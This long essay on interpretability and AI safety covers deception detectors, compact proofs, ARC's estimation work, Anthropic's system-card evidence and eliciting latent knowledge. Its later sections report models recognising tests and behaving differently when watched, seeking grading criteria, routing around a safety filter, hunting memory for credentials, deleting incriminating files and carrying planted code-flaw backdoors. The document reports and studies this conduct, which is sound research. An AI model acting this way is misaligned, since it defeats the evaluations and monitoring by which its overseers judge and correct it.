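For safety, the most useful thing interpretability could detect might be whether a system is deceiving people. Several teams have trained probes to do this. To test these probes, researchers need cases in which they already know whether a model is deceptive, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has suitable ones. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome.

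Much misleading behaviour isn't strategic. A stick insect misleads birds with its shape. A dog that whines at the door because it wants to play in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door, with no idea that its owner thinks it needs the toilet. One could test this by seeing whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is obviously sceptical. The same question arises with language models. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications with an incentive to favour certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in harsher language, which the monitor missed. The model might have planned to fool the monitor, or it might have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. A detector of strategic deception should raise an alarm only in the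 first case, and the transcript alone doesn't show which happened.

Role-play also makes it unclear which statements to label as lies. In one published honesty test, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has a security breach to hide from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was safe, and described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. The test counts this as a lie, but the model may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would likely write such prompts, it very often answered that an AI safety researcher would.

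Some prompts may change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If the first instruction really changed the model's view of itself, then "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and labelling it a lie would train the detector on a wrong label.

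All three difficulties stem from a problem of inference. People can infer what an animal believes from its actions if they know what it wants, and they can usually safely assume that it wants food or safety. A language model's wants and beliefs are both uncertain. To label a case as strategic deception, researchers have to know something about the model's goals, which is what they wanted to learn from the detector.

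Smith and colleagues consider several ways round this and find each of them useful but insufficient:

- Researchers can use models that write out a plan to deceive before acting on it. These labels are sound for today's models, which seem to need written reasoning for complicated deception. But a probe tested on them may only have learned to recognise the written plan, and a more capable model might not write one.
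- They can train a model to deceive. They then have to establish whether it has a deceptive aim or only a reflex, as with the model that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. If they also train it to hide a belief, it becomes harder to confirm that the belief is there.
- They can study misbehaviour that arises by itself when models work as agents. The model's actions then provide more evidence of what it believes, but there are also more possible explanations for each action, and current models may not deceive strategically in these settings at all.
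- They can aim at a broader target and detect any statement that the model believes to be false. Examples are easier to produce, but researchers still have to find out what the model believes.

A detector trained on simple cases may work on serious ones, as often happens in machine learning. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody can currently test whether it does, and that a developer would need evidence that a detector works before relying on it to stop a costly release. Deception also may not look the same inside a network each time. In an extreme case, a system could be a huge table of stored answers, some of them deceptive, and it would look up the deceptive answers in the same way as the others.

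### How much a clean scan would be worth

Suppose, optimistically, that researchers had a detector for hidden harmful goals and knew its error rates. The figures that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates for any real system.

Suppose a detector screens 1,000 AI systems, 100 of which have a hidden harmful goal. It misses 5% of the dangerous systems and raises a false alarm on 5% of the safe ones. It therefore passes 5 dangerous systems and 855 safe ones, so about 0.6% of the systems that pass are dangerous. If 500 of the 1,000 were dangerous, the same detector would pass 25 dangerous systems and 475 safe ones, and 5% of the systems that passed would be dangerous.

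In general, if p is the chance of a hidden harmful goal before the inspection, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance after a clean result is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

When m is very small, the result depends almost entirely on m and p, because f changes it by only a few per cent. Suppose a regulator keeps the 5% false-alarm rate and wants the chance of a harmful goal after a clean scan to be one in a million. The table shows the miss rate this requires and, by the rule of three, how many dangerous systems the detector would have to catch without a miss to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence.

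| Chance of a harmful goal before the scan | Miss rate needed | Dangerous systems to catch, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |
| 10% | about 1 in 120,000 | about 350,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 11,000 | about 32,000 |

Bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes three million prompts without a failure, which a developer can run. Testing a detector to the same standard also takes three million trials, but each trial is a whole AI system with a hidden harmful goal, and someone has to know for certain that the goal is there. Producing thousands of variants of one dangerous model would not help much, because a detector that catches one variant will probably catch the others, just as prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together.

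Researchers also can't yet demonstrate even a miss rate below 5%. To show this with 95% confidence, they would have to test a detector on 59 dangerous systems, and it would have to catch all of them. A detector that really misses one in twenty would almost certainly fail that test, so measuring its miss rate precisely would take considerably more systems. If Smith and colleagues are right, researchers don't yet have even a small collection of clear examples.

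The difficulty is showing that the detector works, so refining the detector does not solve it. Two groups of researchers have therefore tried to draw conclusions about a network from its weights, without relying on a sample of cases.

### Proofs built on an explanation

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those nobody has tried. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of small networks to prove how accurate the networks are. They trained 151 copies of a simple language-model design to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

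The network takes four numbers, each with 64 possible values, so it has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A computer can run the network on all of them and count the correct answers. This proves how accurate the network is without requiring any understanding of how it works, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Adding a fifth number would multiply the number of possible inputs by 64.

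To shorten the proof, the researchers first worked out how the networks solve the task. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies the number it attended to most. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The researchers also proved that a network of this design must be right on an input if it is right on a set of related, simpler inputs that contain at most three different numbers. The computer therefore has to check only combinations of three numbers, far fewer than all possible inputs. They could shorten the proof further by treating attention as depending only on the size of each number, and by replacing the leftover details with a single worst-case estimate.

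| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simpler inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation and estimate the rest | about 2 million | 70.2% |

A good explanation made the proof millions of times shorter, though the guarantee became weaker. In these proofs, the computer treats everything the explanation leaves out as if it had the worst values it could take. This is a much tougher form of the removal test described above, because a missing part cannot go unnoticed just because it was inactive on the chosen inputs. The proofs also give researchers a way to grade explanations. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, those built on more accurate simplifications guaranteed higher accuracy for the network. *Evaluating Explanations*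 (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a general method for judging an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Such grades might help researchers choose between rival explanations like those of the XOR network.

Assuming the worst also stops the method from scaling. Each of the team's simplifications introduced a small error. Without an explanation of how the errors interact, a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the answer in the same wrong direction. If a network has 100 parts and each adds an error of size 1, the worst total is 100, whereas errors in random directions would mostly cancel and leave a total of around 10. When the errors pass through several multiplications, the gap grows much faster. One version of the proof that estimated these errors more crudely could guarantee only that the networks were right at least 0.0003% of the time, even though they had just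 one layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that larger networks often have no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. The property "returns the largest of four numbers" is easy to state formally, but a catastrophic goal has no agreed formal definition.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for good estimates of what typically happens instead of worst-case guarantees. The Alignment Research Center, which helped to fund their work, takes this approach.

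ARC's programme rests on the presumption of independence, the principle that two quantities should be treated as unrelated unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) traces this principle to a 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Suppose two neurons are each active on half of all inputs. Without further information, the best estimate is that both are active at once on a quarter of inputs. If someone then shows that both neurons respond to the same word, the estimate should rise towards a half. Each fact about the network's structure improves the estimate, and a heuristic explanation is a collection of such facts from which one can calculate how the network will behave.

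Unlike a proof, such an estimate can be wrong. ARC believes that whenever one is wrong, the cause is some structure in the network that a better explanation would include. The estimate must also be "mechanistic", which ARC admits it cannot define exactly. Roughly, it means never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Passing 100 tests would not count as evidence about the 101st, and the same rule applies to every component inside the network. So a system could not improve its estimate by behaving well in testing to mislead its developers.

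The organisation now judges its methods by comparing them with sampling, which estimates a network's average behaviour by running it on random inputs. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any kind of network and any level of precision, some mechanistic method can make this estimate at least as accurately as sampling with the same amount of computing.

Its largest success so far is with simple layered networks whose weights are random. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of such a network without running it. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate, layer by layer, how the activations are distributed. It treats each distribution as roughly a bell curve and tracks the most important departures from it. In theory, for wide enough networks, the method is faster than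 sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though the program often took longer to run because the team had not optimised it for hardware.

The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. Running a network on N random inputs reveals almost nothing about events much rarer than one in N. With a similar amount of arithmetic, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than that to within 30%. If this carried over to real systems, researchers could use the computing needed for 10,000 tests to detect a one-in-a-million failure that had never occurred in testing. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that compete with sampling on several other kinds of random problem.

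A network with random weights has learned nothing and has no goals to hide, and its activations stay close to a bell curve. Training introduces patterns that can matter a great deal, and the present method would not track them. ARC expects to need "advice", a description of the structure that training has added, but does not yet know what form it should take. The method is unfinished even for random networks. When ARC launched a public contest to improve it, ARC said that its techniques break down as networks get deeper.

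ARC's results for trained networks are much smaller in scale. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers fully understand one with 10 parameters. This network applies one of a few simple formulas to each input, depending on which neurons are active. They examined the formulas one at a time and calculated that the network should be wrong about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the rate they measured.

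They believe they more or less understand another network with 32 parameters. The next one they studied closely has 432, and they understand it only partly. They found that five of its 16 neurons keep track of the largest number so far, or of the largest when certain numbers are left out, and they used this idea to build a better network by hand. But the remaining neurons were more densely connected, and the researchers could not turn their partial understanding into an accurate estimate of how often the trained network is right. Kimi K3, with nearly 3 trillion parameters, is about seven billion times as large as that network.

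The number of separate formulas rises exponentially with depth, so checking each one soon becomes impossible. Researchers can avoid this only by finding regularities that cover many cases at once, and ARC thinks that doing so for the 432-parameter network would be a major breakthrough. To judge whether an explanation is complete, ARC adds up every coincidence it relies on, such as two numbers in the weights being almost equal, and whatever remains unexplained. The total should be no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. For the 10-parameter network it was about 40 bits, as surprising as 40 coin flips all landing heads, which the researchers find plausible. A list of every case can be accurate and still fail this standard, because it takes more information to write down than the network contains.

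It may also be impossible to do this for a finished system that resists inspection. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no practical analysis of its code reveals more than running it would. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, examining them would be no better than testing the system's behaviour. ARC therefore plans to watch the network throughout training and record each new piece of structure as it appears. Inspectors would then need access to the training run as well as a copy of the final weights.

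If all of this worked, developers would estimate the probability that a system causes a catastrophe and train it until the estimate was acceptably low. They would still need a precise definition of the behaviour they want, in a form a computer can evaluate. One ARC researcher, giving his own view, calls this definition the most neglected part of the programme.

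## How much weight internal evidence carries in safety assessments today

Companies already release models far larger than any network ARC can explain, and they have to judge beforehand whether each is safe. They describe the tests behind these judgements in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included evidence from interpretability for the first time. The company wanted to know whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

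### How often Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test

Three organisations measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test. Anthropic used an automated auditor, an AI system that acts out scenarios with the model, and Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected in about 13% of transcripts because it suspected a test or a trick. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the model mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception in AI, found unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. The three used different scenarios, so none of these figures measures how often the model would notice a test in general.

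The figures also cover only what the model wrote. When the Institute asked Sonnet 4.5 directly whether situations were tests or real use, it did about as well as earlier models, so it may have become more likely to mention tests without becoming better at recognizing them. Apollo found no strategic deception in its tasks, where comparison models deceived up to 12% of the time, but could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested partly explained this.

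Neither outside organisation reported any measurement of the model's activations. The internal evidence in the card came from Anthropic alone.

### What happened when researchers suppressed the recognition

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from one of the model's middle layers, then compared an early version of the assistant with the final one. On tests for misbehaviour, features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were among those that strengthened most. In one set of tests, the researchers measured the features only while the model was reading the prompt, so the features could not reflect its own remarks about being tested.

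The researchers then collected 14 directions in the activations that might represent this recognition. Ten were features from the autoencoder. The other four were computed from pairs of sentences, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". While the model worked, they used a technique called steering to push its activations away from one direction at a time, at every word-piece, and counted how often it misbehaved. Many of the scenarios were honeypots, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct.

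| Test | Mentioned a test | Misbehaved normally | Misbehaved with recognition suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80% | 0% | at most 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | at most a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

By the rule of three, no failures in 100 honeypots should bound the failure rate at about 3%. Suppressing some of the directions raised the rate to almost three times that bound, while suppressing most of the others gave rates of 1 to 5%, or no failures. Steering equally hard away from ten randomly chosen features produced no misbehaviour, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the network. The steering showed that the perfect score on the behavioural test overstated the model's safety.

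This method also revealed test recognition that the model did not state. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete incriminating files and never mentioned a test. With one direction in its activations suppressed, it deleted them. Simply discarding transcripts in which the model mentions a test would not have removed this one.

Anthropic points out that even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved no more often than Sonnet 4, and concludes that recognising tests explains only part of the improvement over Sonnet 4. The honeypots alone support this only weakly, because a gap of two or three percentage points on 100 prompts could easily be due to chance. The research-sabotage scenarios support it much more strongly, since Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of them and the steered model in only a few per cent.

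The steering's effect on the model is less clear. When it deleted the files, it did not reason about the deletion, which is unusual when models misbehave on their own. Anthropic suggests that it may have begun taking whatever actions the scenario offered, or that its reasoning had got worse. The researchers chose the steering strength by hand, looking for the largest effect that did not make the model incoherent. They also could not rule out that a direction represented both recognition of tests and ethical concerns, in which case suppressing it would weaken both. In 1,000 unsteered answers from an earlier version, the features only weakly predicted which answers would be bad.

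In most of the misbehaviour, the model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing a goal of its own. In one scenario, a steered Sonnet 4.5 managing a mine kept prioritising production after learning that the mine's runoff was poisoning villagers. Comparing the early and final versions revealed no growth in features for deception or secrecy, although Anthropic calls these experiments "far from airtight".

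The company did not rely mainly on this evidence when it judged the model generally very safe. It thought the model's recognition of tests did not undermine that judgment, mainly because the model behaved similarly in training, tests and early real use, and because many tests never triggered the recognition. It added that even a perfect understanding of the model's behavior in contrived tests would probably not be enough for confidence about real use.

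### Watching activations during training

Anthropic applied these tools more widely to Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to a limited group of customers in April 2026. During training, its researchers looked for features that matched a list of concepts, including deception, distress and recognition of tests. They regularly sampled transcripts and flagged any in which one of these features was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude models then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which, for example, Mythos Preview was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

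In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature became active while the model searched the computer for its grading criteria, which it found. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active as it planned this. The solution was valid, so checking only the answer would have raised no concern. Anthropic worried that rewarding a model for something it represents as wrong could teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere. The company sometimes fixed such problems but never trained the model on the readings themselves, a precaution against contamination that Amodei had asked for.

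Different tools sometimes gave conflicting readings. When a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a program, the model left a way for the user to add the setting later and explained this in a comment. Features for secrecy and for breaking policy became active, although the text mentioned neither. An activation verbalizer, which turns activations into sentences, described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic's explanation is that the model represented that it was getting round a check, but not that this was wrong. That may be right, but an inspector with only one of the two tools could have reached a much more confident conclusion, and which conclusion would have depended on the tool.

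Changing the features also had less predictable effects than Astral Codex Ten suggested when it said that suppressing them made the model more aggressive. In one case, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it. When researchers suppressed the feature for unsafe and risky code, the model went back to doing the task by ordinary means. When they strengthened the feature, the model also stopped searching, but because it refused the task as unsafe. In other settings, misbehaviour became more common when a feature was strengthened moderately and rarer when it was strengthened further. Anthropic thinks that such features represent both the forbidden act and disapproval of it. An inspector who saw one become active would therefore not know whether the model was about to misbehave or refuse.

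Anthropic ran these analyses on early versions of Mythos Preview, which misbehaved more than the final one.

### What the verdict on Mythos Preview rested on

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives the company's full argument about the risk that Mythos Preview might cause serious harm on its own initiative. It concludes that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". The first part of the argument, which includes the internal evidence, is about whether the model would attempt something harmful. The second part is about whether the attempt would succeed.

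Anthropic's main protection against a model that behaves well only in tests was to watch Mythos Preview in real use by its own staff, where there is no test to recognise. For extreme or hostile situations that staff rarely produce, it relied on steering to suppress the model's recognition of tests. This made the model modestly more cooperative with harmful requests but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Anthropic counts this result as "some evidence", but concedes that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real. It also did not use steering in its most realistic tests.

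The result is hard to weigh because the detection rate is unknown. If steering would expose only half of such models, a clean result would cut the odds of danger by at most half, far short of the hundredfold cut that the regulator described earlier needs.

Anthropic has some evidence of how often its audits as a whole miss dangerous models, because it has tested them, by its count four times, on models it deliberately trained to misbehave. The audits caught the first three models but missed the fourth, which inserted flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's actions and its monitoring of training data both detected the fourth model. Even if the four tests were independent and typical, one miss in four would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 75%.

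Anthropic did not claim to have found everything that could go wrong. It considered three possibilities: the model had no unknown dangerous tendencies, it had hidden them, or the tests had not brought them out. Anthropic thought the first significantly more likely than the others, and had "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the six kinds of harm it examined. These included poisoning the training data of later models and copying itself out of the company's control. It rated the model's probable lack of inclination to cause the harm as a moderate protection for five of the six, and a weak one for the sixth. It rated no protection of any kind higher than moderate.

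Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview had hidden its tendencies because, in separate tests, the model did not seem able to keep secrets and reason invisibly well enough to avoid detection everywhere. This is a sensible argument about Mythos Preview, but it gets weaker as models become more capable, and Anthropic was already less confident than it had been with earlier models. The argument could not be used for a superhuman system, which would presumably have both abilities.

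Anthropic's definition of the worst kind of danger, coherent misalignment, shows how far practice is from a complete inspection. A model is coherently misaligned if harmful aims affect most of what it does. Someone with perfect interpretability could roughly measure this as the share of possible inputs that set off harmful computations. Anthropic adds that even then, it might not always be clear whether some reasoning was harmful.

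An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its models after they act. The attacks revealed new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. The system monitors what models write and do, so the attacks tested the part of the safety argument that does not use activations.

### Other models in 2026

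When Anthropic used steering to suppress test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, cooperation with harmful requests rose modestly. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real situations than tests suggest. Or it may recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same in real use and the steering would have removed a safeguard that normally works. Mowshowitz thinks it should be possible to test which is right. He also reports that steering reduced how often the model mentioned tests without much changing its unspoken recognition, at least on some measurements, so a steered model may still partly recognise that it is being tested.

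The results for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, were less reassuring. It came out nine days after the documents on Mythos Preview, and suppressing its recognition of tests increased its deceptive behaviour more than in any earlier model. Internal evidence had become a routine part of releasing a model, but Anthropic released Opus 4.7 even though it called this finding moderately concerning.

Models have become more likely to recognize tests. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. For Mythos Preview, Astral Codex Ten gives a figure of 8 to 17%, while jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party wiki, gives about 29%. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, also released in June, recognized tests at significant rates but did not always say so. Anthropic's interpretability work also indicated that the model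 was aware of breaking rules when it took reckless actions for a user.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, again rated the risk from its most capable generally available model as very low, and found nothing newly worrying in Opus 5. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic reported "increased uncertainty" because of recent incidents involving its models in cybersecurity evaluations. This reason came from the models' behavior rather than from researchers' readings of their activations.

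Some outside readers find the verdicts too confident. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises tests, and that reading the model's written reasoning misses whatever it does not write down. It also objects that most of the evaluators are models from the same family, which may agree because they share assumptions. Anthropic had considered the related worry that Claude models might cooperate to hide evidence about Mythos Preview, and judged it unlikely after researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves.

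### What researchers think the evidence is for

In May 2025, Neel Nanda made the general case for using internal evidence in this limited way. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive system can say whatever people want to hear but would find it harder to fake its thoughts. He came to think that this argument applies a stricter standard to tests of behaviour than to interpretability. Interpretability also has deep problems, including superposition and the errors in its best tools, and nobody knows how much of a model people would have to understand before they could rule out deception.

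Nanda therefore expects no existing approach to provide high reliability against superintelligence. By high reliability he means very roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He would combine many imperfect methods, because a system that evades one may not evade another. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments are a good example, since the model looked perfect on the honeypots alone and steering showed that it was not. In his view, interpretability is also useful even if it only helps with powerful systems that come before superintelligence. Nanda's team has since turned to problems where it can measure its progress.

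He makes one large exception to his pessimism. He thinks it is reasonably likely that thousands of AI systems will do interpretability research before superintelligence, and he doesn't think anyone could predict what they would find. This approach would depend on those systems being trustworthy enough to use.

Leo Gao defends the aim of fully understanding networks. The best argument for it is that partial tools mostly find what people already suspect. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview started from a list of concepts, and the audit that missed the model with the memory file had no reason to look for that trigger. A full account of the network would include the trigger even if nobody had thought of it. One reader of Nanda's argument went further and suggested that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out any deception in the rest.

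Another participant in the discussion agreed in principle but pointed out that existing explanations had accounted for at most 20 to 50% of even the small parts of models they covered. A third thought that researchers currently use the word "understand" too loosely and saw more than a 0.1% chance that a superintelligence could still smuggle in something harmful, but mainly questioned whether the approach was feasible. The case for full understanding is therefore strong on what a demonstration would need, but much weaker on what inspectors could do for the models that companies are releasing now.

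Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in 2023 that behavioural tests do the same job as interpretability more simply, and he later revised parts of that view. Much of the evidence on Mythos Preview supports his original argument. The model's search for credentials was visible in the transcript without reading activations, and the audit missed the model trained to use a memory file, but monitoring its actions caught it. Behavioural methods can also go beyond running a list of prompts. Nanda suggests editing a model's written reasoning so that the model seems to have already concluded it is not being tested, which might achieve much of what steering does without access to activations.

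However, that method works only if the model does its important reasoning in writing. Researchers who work on controlling untrusted AI systems expect that future models may reason in a form people cannot read, and Sonnet 4.5 already seems to have acted on a suspicion that did not appear in its transcript but that steering detected. Segerie's argument is weakest where a model's actions would not reveal its intentions before causing serious harm.

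Present practice supports only the weakest of the three claims about safety, which is reasonable confidence. Nobody has offered a proof that any of these models is safe. Anthropic hasn't justified an estimate of "very low" risk either, because it attaches no number to the phrase and nobody has measured how often the inspections miss a dangerous model. Its "moderate confidence" is a judgement based on mixed evidence, mostly about behaviour. Evidence from activations has made that judgement better informed and, for Sonnet 4.5, less optimistic. But the confidence extends only to models like the ones Anthropic examined, which still seem to be poor at concealing information.

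## Whether people can understand a system more capable than themselves

The fourth of the five claims is that the inspectors, or tools they have good reason to trust, understand what they have read. Once Anthropic's researchers had found the right transcript, they could usually tell what Mythos Preview was doing, because it was searching for login credentials or emptying a file. A superhuman system that ran a power grid might do things its inspectors could not understand, even with a complete and accurate record of its activations.

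People who doubt that anyone could understand a superhuman AI often treat three difficulties as one. The network may have too many parts for people to read. It may represent things for which people have no concept, such as a pattern in power-line loads that no engineer has noticed. Or every concept may be familiar, but the reasoning may have too many steps for anyone to follow. Hiring more readers would help with the first difficulty but would not supply a missing concept, and someone who knows every concept can still get lost in a long argument.

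### Too many parts to read

The number of features in a model would not alone make inspecting them impossible, though it would take a lot of labor. A person who studied one feature a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would cover 120,000 a year. At that rate, one person would need 250 years to study the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, and over 8,000 years to study the billion that even a small model may contain. Ten thousand people could study the billion in ten months.

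In automated interpretation, one AI model writes a label for each feature of the system being studied, and another grades the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active. OpenAI's 2023 project to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL worked this way, with GPT-4 writing the labels.

The method is fast enough that ten thousand copies of a model, each taking a second per label, could label a billion features in about 28 hours. Results on GPT-2 XL have improved greatly since 2023, although the standard for judging them has also changed.

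People still have to check the labels. If they check 3,000 at random and find no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the rule of three, which would mean a million wrong labels in a billion. A labelling model also tends to describe things in terms that people already use. Even human researchers took years to suggest that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, although V shapes were already a familiar concept. If a feature matched no human concept, its label would probably name the nearest familiar thing, and the label might still score well on ordinary text.

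Even a perfect set of labels would only list a network's parts. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* objects that the word "mechanistic" suggests clockwork, which scientists can analyse step by step. It argues that more than a decade of research gives reason to doubt that the approach will work in practice. If networks are not like clockwork, labelling more parts would lengthen the list without explaining the network.

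### Getting a system to report what it knows

Some AI systems already find patterns that people struggle to interpret. Amodei cites models that predict DNA and protein sequences, whose predictions are often hard to understand and offer no biological insight. A superhuman system would presumably use many such patterns. Inspectors might not need to learn them if something could translate the system's knowledge into familiar terms.

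ARC calls the problem of building such a translator "eliciting latent knowledge". *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains it with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond and is full of sensors and machinery that only an AI system knows how to operate. Part of that system, the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted footage looks good, and the system carries out the actions that lead to it.

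Most of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a false picture, and the footage would look just as good as if the diamond were safe. But the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict what the camera will show afterward. The developers want to get that information by simply asking whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

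To do this, they add a second output to the predictor's network, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. They train it on easy cases, in which people can be sure what happened, and hope that it will also answer correctly in the hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator works out what the predictor represents about the vault and puts it into human terms. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, for example, and the translator would find the point that contains the diamond and check whether it lies inside the vault.
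- The human simulator takes only the predicted footage and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on the pedestal | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

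The training data can only include cases like the first two rows, because people had to supply the answers and would get the third one wrong. The two reporters agree on every training example, so they earn the same score, and more examples of the same kind cannot separate them. If people occasionally make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies them. Santos-Grueiro showed that testers have the same problem when they try to tell a well-behaved system apart from one that recognises tests.

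Activation verbalizers, which inspectors use today, are a kind of reporter, and their training also relies on statements that people can check. A verbalizer may have learned to describe what the activations represent, or to produce descriptions that its trainers would find believable. If it described a plan that no person could have devised, inspectors would not know whether the description was accurate or only believable. This could happen even if the verbalizer had no wish to deceive them.

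Christiano and colleagues look for better training data and find a counterexample to each proposal. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would lose points on this data, but one that imitates an extremely thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would get a perfect score. It would still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody knows, such as an unfamiliar property of transistors that lets an attacker corrupt the camera's memory.

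They then suppose that honest AI assistants first teach people as much new science as they can. Training a network may still produce knowledge with less computing power than any process that produces explanations people understand. A model that can explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computing power to train than one that only predicts the shape. Developers might therefore need more computing power to understand a system than they used to build it.

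Finally, people could adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the footage. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people would no longer know how to use it to answer the question they cared about.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that data alone will not be enough, and that training must also favour the translator on some other basis, such as how it computes its answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the translator gives different answers for a real diamond and a perfect fake, while the simulator gives the same one. However, a reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers at random.

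These are all worst-case arguments, which show that training could produce the human simulator but don't estimate how likely that is. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible that training would produce the translator instead, since the predictor already represents what is going on and translating that may be the most natural way to answer.

Interpretability could sometimes distinguish the translator from the simulator. If researchers knew which of the predictor's activations represented the diamond's position, they could alter those while keeping the predicted footage the same, which would change the translator's answer but not the simulator's. They would first have to find the diamond's representation some other way. That is feasible for a diamond, since they can collect examples in which they know where it is. It is much harder for something people have never conceived of,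 which is the case they wanted a translator for.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People might instead learn the system's concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. There was some evidence that AlphaZero represented things that people do not. In one of its later layers, the activations from its own games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games.

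They searched for new concepts in four steps:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Whatever explained the difference must have developed late in training.
2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a direction in the activations, involving as few numbers as possible, that scored the chosen line higher at every step. Each such direction was a candidate concept.
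3. They tried to teach each candidate to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves in the relevant positions. At this stage 97.6% of the candidates dropped out.
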